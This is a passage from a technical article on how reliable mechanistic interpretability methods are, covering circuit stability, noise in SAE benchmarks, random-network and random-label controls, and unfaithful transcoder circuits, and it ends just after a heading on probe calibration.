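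Here the output is a number, such as how much more likely the model makes the right answer than a wrong one. The researcher averages each edge's scores over a set of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. Measuring every edge exactly takes too long in a large network, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux's group repeated this procedure under different conditions on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks included completing a date range with a year later than the one in the prompt. In some runs the group changed the prompts by generating new ones, paraphrasing them, or resampling them at random 100 times, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. In other runs it changed the method, for instance by estimating the scores differently, taking a median instead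 of a sum, or changing what replaced the original signal.

To compare two circuits, the group used the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

If two circuits of 20 edges have 14 in common, they share 14 of 26 distinct edges, so J = 0.54. Resampling the prompts gave an average J of 0.56, so a typical pair of circuits was about as similar as these two. New prompts gave 0.79 and paraphrases 0.80. Resampling may be a harsher test because a resampled set contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts.

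Changing the method had larger effects. On the date task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits had three edges in common, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so this error rate was no basis for preferring either one. The lowest index in the comparison, 0.071, came from the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. It is less informative because none of the circuits for that task explained much. They all had 12 edges or fewer, and their outputs differed from the model's on more than two thirds of the prompts.

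Some of the variation comes from the network itself, so a better tool would not remove it. When the group computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average. An edge can matter for one prompt and hardly at all for the next. Gradient estimates added noise, and their standard deviation was often larger than their average.

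Méloux's group tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if resampling gives an average Jaccard index above 0.8. The average in the group's own experiments was well below that. The group also points out that instability does not prove that several circuits explain a task equally well, which was the case in the XOR networks. Some of the disagreement between resampled circuits might disappear with more prompts or better estimates.

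### An audit of the SAE benchmarks

People who design SAEs compare them using benchmark scores, and a benchmark is also an instrument whose readings may not repeat. The standard collection of tests is SAEBench. David Chanin, who co-created the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench, checked its measures of SAE quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Several of the tests evaluate latents as detectors. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a handful of latents to recognise a property such as the language of a text. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires.

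The other tests involve interventions. RAVEL measures whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone, as in the Paris and Tokyo edits. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a profession classifier trained only on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is a man. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the bias falls. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work.

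Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's own random seed. The SAE never changed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Test | Mean score | Coefficient of variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
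| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The 23 percent figure looks large partly because the average TPP score is close to zero. At some other settings the figure was higher, up to 39 percent.

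The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each tested once, that noise in the test would produce less than 5 percent of the time. If s is the standard deviation, the gap is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 replaces the more familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For SCR with 500 latents removed, s is 0.022, so the threshold is 0.086. If one SAE scores 0.35 and another 0.41, the gap of 0.06 could easily be noise. Running the test three times on each SAE and averaging lowers the threshold to about 2.3 s, or 0.05, and the same gap would then count. (The audit's text gives 1.6 s for three runs, but its formula gives 2.3.)

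A gap above the threshold shows that these two SAEs differ, but it doesn't show that one design is better, because retraining either SAE from a new seed could change its score.

Chanin next trained four SAEs of very different designs and scored them repeatedly as they trained. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At SCR's usual setting of ten latents, the score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

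To check validity as well as repeatability, the audit used 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with planted features. For each test, Chanin calculated the rank correlation between the test's scores and how well the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones. The correlation is 1 if both rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Sparse probing did reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to learn. But it could not separate good SAEs from better ones, because almost all scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks with 16 latents. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This check could not cover automated interpretability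 and RAVEL, because they need real language.

Designers usually compare similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and the RAVEL score in the table. On SCR and TPP at their usual settings, each seed produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by luck. This part of the audit used only Gemma-2-2B, so the tests may distinguish SAEs better on other models.

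Chanin also tested deliberately broken SAEs. In one, every latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. Its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability did not change, because those tests depend only on how the latents fire. Another had random weights, with a threshold set so that the usual number of latents fired. It did worse on every test, but still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, against 0.858 for the real SAE. Someone who saw only the 0.744 might have mistaken the random SAE for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

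### Networks that have learned nothing

A more demanding null control trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model whose learning has been erased. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether each latent fired on the highlighted words in new texts.

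In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower.

The test could still detect a complete lack of structure. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and interpretability scores fell almost to chance. In a randomised network, by contrast, each word still enters with its own consistent vector, and the layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "cat", and a language model can describe it correctly.

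Heap and colleagues suspected that latents for more abstract ideas did require training. As a rough test, they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the latent's activation that falls on a given token. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it stayed low, so their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. This suggests that latents for an idea expressed in many different words needed training. High entropy is not enough to identify them, though, since the latents from the fresh-noise control had high entropy as well.

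A failed null control of this kind shows that a high score can occur without the learned computation it was supposed to indicate, so the score alone is not evidence of that computation. The trained network's latents may still be meaningful, and researchers can test how far its score exceeds that of a random network. The result also depends on whether the null case really contained nothing to find. A randomised transformer still contains information about words, so an SAE can correctly find latents for words there even though the network has not learned them.

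Different null cases test different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a range of them, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained version of the model, and calls passing a comparison with a random network a low bar. That comparison can rule out an explanation that would fit any network, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained one. Some tools do find more in trained networks than in random ones. Earlier researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

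### Random labels for probes

With probes, researchers can leave the network as it is and randomise the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

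selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more powerful probe's score on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because that probe could do nearly as well with meaningless labels. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units reduced its accuracy on the control task to 80.6 percent but barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

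Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Other researchers disputed the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unlike language and easy to solve by memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74 percent on such a task, although other tests had suggested the method was especially selective. Its explanation is that activations may still contain the information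 needed to predict random labels. Activations identify words, so good performance on the control may reflect what the network represents as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

A more useful control tests for the specific shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so position doesn't help tell them apart.

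The study measures performance by the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would score 0.5. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. Position alone therefore does not explain their performance, though some other shortcut could.

### Chance findings among thousands of latents

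In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain areas where activity appeared related to the task. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, although the usual statistical corrections would probably remove these correlations.

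SAEs are especially prone to this problem because they have so many latents. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, none of which is related to whether a review is positive. A researcher tests each one for a correlation at the 5 percent level, which allows a false alarm one time in twenty. About 1,638 latents will pass. If 300 latents do track sentiment and the test catches 80 percent of them, the researcher's list will contain 240 real findings and about 1,623 accidental ones, so 87 percent of it will be wrong.

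The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each latent must pass a threshold of about 0.00015 percent. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it discards weak but real effects. Researchers can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with a method called knockoffs.

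For each latent, the computer generates a fake one, the knockoff. It has the same statistical relations to the other latents but adds no information about the label. The computer then fits one classifier to the real and fake latents together and calculates, for each pair,

W = |weight of the real latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent has no bearing on the label once the others are known, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W above t. The method selects every latent with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

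(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

where 0.1 is the chosen false discovery rate. Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for Pythia 70M, keeping only the 512 most active of its 32,768 latents. The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 latents passed. For the formula to hold, no more than 11 can have had a W of −0.158 or below.

About 13 of the 129 would then be false on average, if the knockoffs closely resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, but most SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so the 10 percent limit is only approximate. One way to check it would be to shuffle the sentiment labels and rerun the procedure.

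The results do not support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75 percent of the 512 latents are noise or spurious correlations, because the method limits false selections but not missed ones. For example, if two latents carry nearly the same information, the classifier may divide the weight between them so that the method selects neither. Selection also shows only that a latent helps to predict the label, not that Pythia uses it. The knockoffs are random, and Enkhbayar used a single seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 latents a run with a different seed would select.

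## Do attribution graphs recover a mechanism that is already known?

A circuit could be wrong even if it came out the same for every set of prompts. Researchers can test an attribution graph by disturbing the network and checking whether it responds as the graph implies. A stricter test is to trace a network whose mechanism they already know and check whether the graph recovers it.

### Disturbing the model

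Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict such reactions. They first needed a number for how much one latent affects another along all the paths in a graph, which they call influence. To calculate it, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose latent A then supplies 0.6 of the input to B, B supplies 0.5 of the input to C, and A also supplies 0.1 of C's input directly. The influence of A on C is

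0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4

For 20 prompts, they removed each latent's contribution from the original 18-layer model and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. The Spearman rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured change averaged 0.72. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which latents most affect which others, although a rank correlation does not show whether the predicted sizes are right. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a comparable result from a similar test on FLUX.1, an image-generation model.

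Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed, as they do when they draw the graph. A direct link from A to B is then the same sum in the graph and in the model, so removing A lowers B almost automatically. The informative part of the test is whether the change in B then changes C as the graph implies. The 0.72 combines direct effects with indirect ones like this, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict indirect effects.

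Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in it and in the original model, then compared how the two sets of activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two shifts of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the sizes were probably about right at that point. Over further layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries matched the sizes less accurately, even though they reconstructed the original activations better.

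The case study results look better than these figures, partly because the tests were coarser. The researchers usually changed a whole group of similar latents at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative values, instead of just switching them off, to get a visible change in the output.

One example is how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. In the graph, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the model handles the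 last digit separately, although the graph did not predict the exact answer.

### Gaps in the graph

An attribution graph doesn't show where its error nodes come from, and Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph these nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or from the words of the prompt. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If the output gets 80 percent of its input from a latent, and that latent gets 80 percent of its input from the prompt, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

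For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders, in which each latent writes only to the output of its own layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their graphs have longer paths, and each extra step adds a chance of reaching an error node.

On unusual text, error nodes can make up most of the graph. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with the letters scrambled, the model refused, but they could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that error nodes often prevented them from tracing the important circuits.

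Neither score measures what the method misses by holding attention fixed. In one failed case, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model correctly answers B. The graph correctly traces the answer to a latent that fires on text following "(B)", but it does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right date. That selection happens in the attention modules. The researchers found by hand three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these mattered, but how the model uses them is still partly conjecture. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases and say that there are many of them.

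Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model takes. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with first-layer latents that write to all later layers, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The shorter graph shows none of this, so it is wrong if the model does work that way.

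### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

Nobody knows for certain how the 18-layer model handles Copenhagen. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* avoids this problem with a network that the researchers built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

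f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, both XORs are true, so the answer should be true. The first neuron gives e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the fourth gives h = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while f and g are both zero. The second layer then computes i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If b were 1 instead, e would be zero and i would be 1 − 1 = 0. The network first finds the XORs, then combines them.

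The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it did so by learning a lookup table, and none of its second-layer latents ever fired. For the input above, one first-layer latent fires. It writes e = 1 and h = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 straight to the second layer's. Four latents work this way, one for each combination of inputs that makes the whole expression true. Four others detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel unwanted output.

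A graph drawn from this transcoder would run from the inputs to one latent, then to the answer. In that graph, the answer does not depend on e and h, so blocking them from reaching the second layer should leave i at 1. Blocking them in the real network would change i to ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reproduced every output, and their second layer used e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

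The training penalty explains the difference. Ameisen and colleagues charge each active latent

tanh(c × activation × length of its output weights)

where c is a constant and the length is calculated over all the layers that the latent writes to, as if they were one long list. Suppose the activation and c are both 1, and each layer needs a contribution of length 1. Two separate latents cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single latent that writes to both layers has an output of length √2, and costs tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers is cheap, so training favours an early latent that does everything over a sequence of latents that follows the network's own steps.

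The researchers suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to two layers would count as 2 instead of 1.41. That would only partly undo the reduction in the penalty. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty for the shared latent would be tanh(2) = 0.96, still well below 1.52. This may be why someone who tried a similar change on the language model Qwen 3 saw little difference in how latents were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts.

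### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If training favours early latents in real models too, the first layers of a cross-layer transcoder should have unusually many active latents. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

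They also ran existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on a few dozen prompts and added up how much each layer's latents contributed directly to the predicted word. The total grew steadily from layer to layer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

This evidence is indirect. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge repeated copies of a latent, so early latents should contribute more in any of them. These totals don't distinguish a latent that legitimately persists through ten layers from one that skips ten layers of computation.

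One prompt uses the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much software. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late latents combine to produce this prediction: one promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb-list group. Its "sell" latents connect mostly to latents in the first two layers that respond to particular words or fire on everything. A researcher would conclude from the per-layer graph that the model uses general grammar with some memorisation, but from the cross-layer graph that it has simply memorised the licence.

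The verb-list latents seem to reflect something real. They fired on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. But as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows how Gemma recalls this text, and the per-layer transcoders could have introduced structure that isn't in the model.

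### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

In an online discussion of this work, one critic said that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. For instance, if a = 3, b = −3 and c = d = 1, then e = 5 and i = 5 − 1 = 4, so the network outputs "true" even though c and d are equal. Someone who understood the two-step mechanism would predict this error, but a lookup table trained on the 16 ordinary inputs gives no particular reason to expect it.

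The researchers agreed that this would be an interesting test, but did not accept that faithfulness is the same as good prediction. Two programs can give the same correct product for every pair of numbers even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. Another critic asked why the missing step matters if a single layer can do the whole task. The researchers replied that perfect reconstruction is not enough, because people use a transcoder to learn how the model solved the task.

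Good predictions may be enough for an engineer, as with the small XOR networks, but only if they also cover changes to the network. The lookup table fails here because it wrongly implies that cutting the link between the layers is harmless. If someone wanted to remove a behaviour by editing the second layer, this graph would show nothing there to edit.

### Memorising an example

Transcoders that handle one layer at a time can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he describes as very preliminary, gives an example in which the network only computes absolute values. It treats each input number separately:

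yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution, with one latent for the positive side of each number and one for the negative. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data identical copies of a single input, p, which is 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises p and outputs p. The network does not treat p specially, so this latent reflects the transcoder's memorisation of p.

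The sparsity penalty again causes the error, because the memorised description of p takes only one active latent, while the correct one takes three. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the strength of the penalty multiplied by the frequency of the repeated input. Training text for language models contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the conditions for this error are common. But the error is hard to spot in language models because they memorise such passages too.

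The memorised latent gives the right answer at p and wrong answers close by. Suppose it fires at

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. At p it fires at 1, and the output is (1, 1, 1), as it should be. If x₁ drops to 0.9, it fires at 0.9, and the output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The correct output is (0.9, 1, 1).

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the first three rows and columns of the two tables are:

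| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, true network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂, true network | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃, true network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y₁, memorised latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂, memorised latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃, memorised latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the nine entries are wrong. Olah adds a penalty during training for the squared difference between the two tables, which would be 6 here. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would cost far too much, so the method picks a random direction v and compares only how the two layers respond to a small step along it:

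‖J_network v − J_transcoder v‖²

This is proportional to the full difference when averaged over many random directions. In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the memorised latent, but some of the other latents were still slightly wrong.

The same comparison should reveal the shortcut in the Boolean network. For the input traced earlier, raising e slightly raises i by the same amount, but the transcoder has no active second-layer latents that could respond. The remedy is less certain for language models, because a transcoder might correct its Jacobian without recovering the mechanism, by learning latents that barely fire but have very large weights. This would reduce sparsity only slightly. Olah also expects superposition to add many small accidental entries to a real model's Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out, so a perfect match is not the goal.

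### Real models with a partly known mechanism

Researchers have also traced language-model behaviours that others had already explained by different methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that, for any starting year, suppress the years before it and promote the years after it.

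Goodfire found latents relevant to the comparison in its cross-layer transcoder, but they followed cruder rules. One of the most influential latents promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, and did not clearly depend on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14. This is partly because Goodfire picked the latents from a graph of a single sentence with the year 1711. Lindsey and colleagues think that the narrow latents probably also reflect how sparse transcoders learn, and that combining graphs for many prompts might give a view closer to Hanna's.

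They describe a similar mismatch for addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show lookup-table latents, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information, not shape. Ameisen and colleagues see more agreement between the two accounts, because both combine a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit.

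Attribution graphs sometimes show an expected intermediate step. When Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph shows latents for Texas leading to latents that promote "Austin". It also shows direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

These comparisons are hard to score because people found the earlier explanations using other imperfect tools. When a graph conflicts with an earlier explanation, either could be wrong.

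### Networks with a circuit built in

Researchers can be certain of the correct circuit if they build it themselves. A compiler called Tracr translates short programs into transformers that carry them out. Unlike trained networks, these transformers have mostly zero weights and no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural networks to follow the same steps as the compiled ones.

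One of the programs reads a string of letters and reports, at each letter, the fraction so far that are "x". A component in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The final answer is 0.50 for "axax" and 0.75 for "xxax". Training runs the new network on "axax" but replaces the first-layer component's output with its output for "xxax". The final answer should then change to 0.75, as it would in the blueprint, and training penalises the network if it does not.

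That procedure already existed, but Gupta and colleagues found that parts of the network with no role in the blueprint could still affect the answer. They therefore also swapped the outputs of those unused parts and penalised any change in the answer, which in this example has to stay at 0.50. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on a validation set. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified version of the task about Mary and John.

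The known circuits pass most tests. Replacing an unused part's output with its average did not affect the answer, but replacing it with zeros sometimes did. Many researchers distrust the test with zeros because it may put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may instead mean their circuits are not entirely correct.

Building such networks is also difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more by the same method. Twenty-one of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs, and one other program took too long to compile, leaving eight networks.

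Because the correct circuit was known, Gupta and colleagues could measure how well automatic methods separate its connections from all the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than most other methods. Edge attribution patching, which uses faster gradient estimates, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC. This ranking may not hold for ordinary models. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the unusual training, and small gradients would put a method that relies on them at a disadvantage.

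The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them, because the networks have too few features for a meaningful result. They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that cannot find the circuit in these networks is unlikely to find one in a large language model.

Researchers can also use the same networks to test whether a circuit can be explained once it has been found. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave 84 of the circuits to AI agents, which could run experiments on each component before describing it. The best agent put 79 percent of the components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common category. For written descriptions of what a component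 does, the best score was only 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with a hypothesis that fitted their observations. They went wrong more often when testing it, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed to run.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Outside such benchmarks, researchers have no correct circuit to compare with, so they rely on a faithfulness score. They keep the connections in the proposed circuit, replace the signals on all other connections with signals from a different prompt, and measure how closely the output matches the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score.

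The faithfulness score was the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over 100 prompts. To decide which circuit in a pair was better, they counted how often each gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts. For the task about the years of a war, they counted valid answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit that does worse on this count gets the higher faithfulness score. The two circuits in a pair were always the same size, so neither could do better by containing more of the model.

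Four automatic methods, including ACDC, produced the circuits. Depending on the method, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs of circuits on four tasks in ordinary trained language models, and 2.5 to 16.2 percent on ten InterpBench networks. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a search method, by replacing some parts of a reference circuit with others. The score misranked some of these pairs too, and sometimes rated an altered circuit above the one built into the network.

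Most of these mistakes were small. In those involving circuits discovered in ordinary models, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model less often than the other circuit by an average of only one to two percentage points. With 100 test prompts, some of those differences could be due to chance.

The two measures can also disagree without this indicating a problem. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 55 percent and John 45 percent. One circuit gives Mary 90 percent, which keeps the answer but has a KL divergence of 0.41. Another gives Mary 45 percent, which changes the answer but has a divergence of only 0.02. Many people would consider the second circuit the closer match.

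Some failures were too large to explain in this way. When Geng and colleagues replaced the outside signals with zeros, the score misranked 53 percent of the altered circuits for the task about years, and choosing by score lost an average of 26 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because they always measured behaviour with signals from other prompts, so the score and the behaviour were measured under different conditions. A researcher's choice of replacement can therefore decide which circuit looks best.

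Their explanation is that the parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it. Replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works, and a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts, with an average loss of 3.4 percentage points. They restored the intact model's signals on some excluded connections, without changing either circuit, and recalculated the scores. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made the better circuit score higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough, often just the signals entering a single component.

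This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can decide the ranking. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes, because the search tried up to 50 random selections for each pair and only one had to work. A useful null control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, which is why Geng and colleagues do not offer the procedure as a better score. They point out that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so even the circuit that does better on their behavioural test may be the wrong one.

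The study is about circuit discovery in general, and its circuits consist of the model's own components and connections, whereas an attribution graph is made of transcoder latents. Researchers usually test an attribution graph by changing a few latents in an otherwise intact model, which avoids replacing most of the network's signals at once. But the test conditions are still artificial, because the attention patterns cannot respond to the change.

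## How are probes calibrated, and how long does the calibration last?

Researchers can check a probe more directly than an attribution graph, because each of the probe's classifications is either right or wrong. The measured error rates apply to one threshold and one version of the model, and they are only as accurate as the test labels.

### Ranking and operating points

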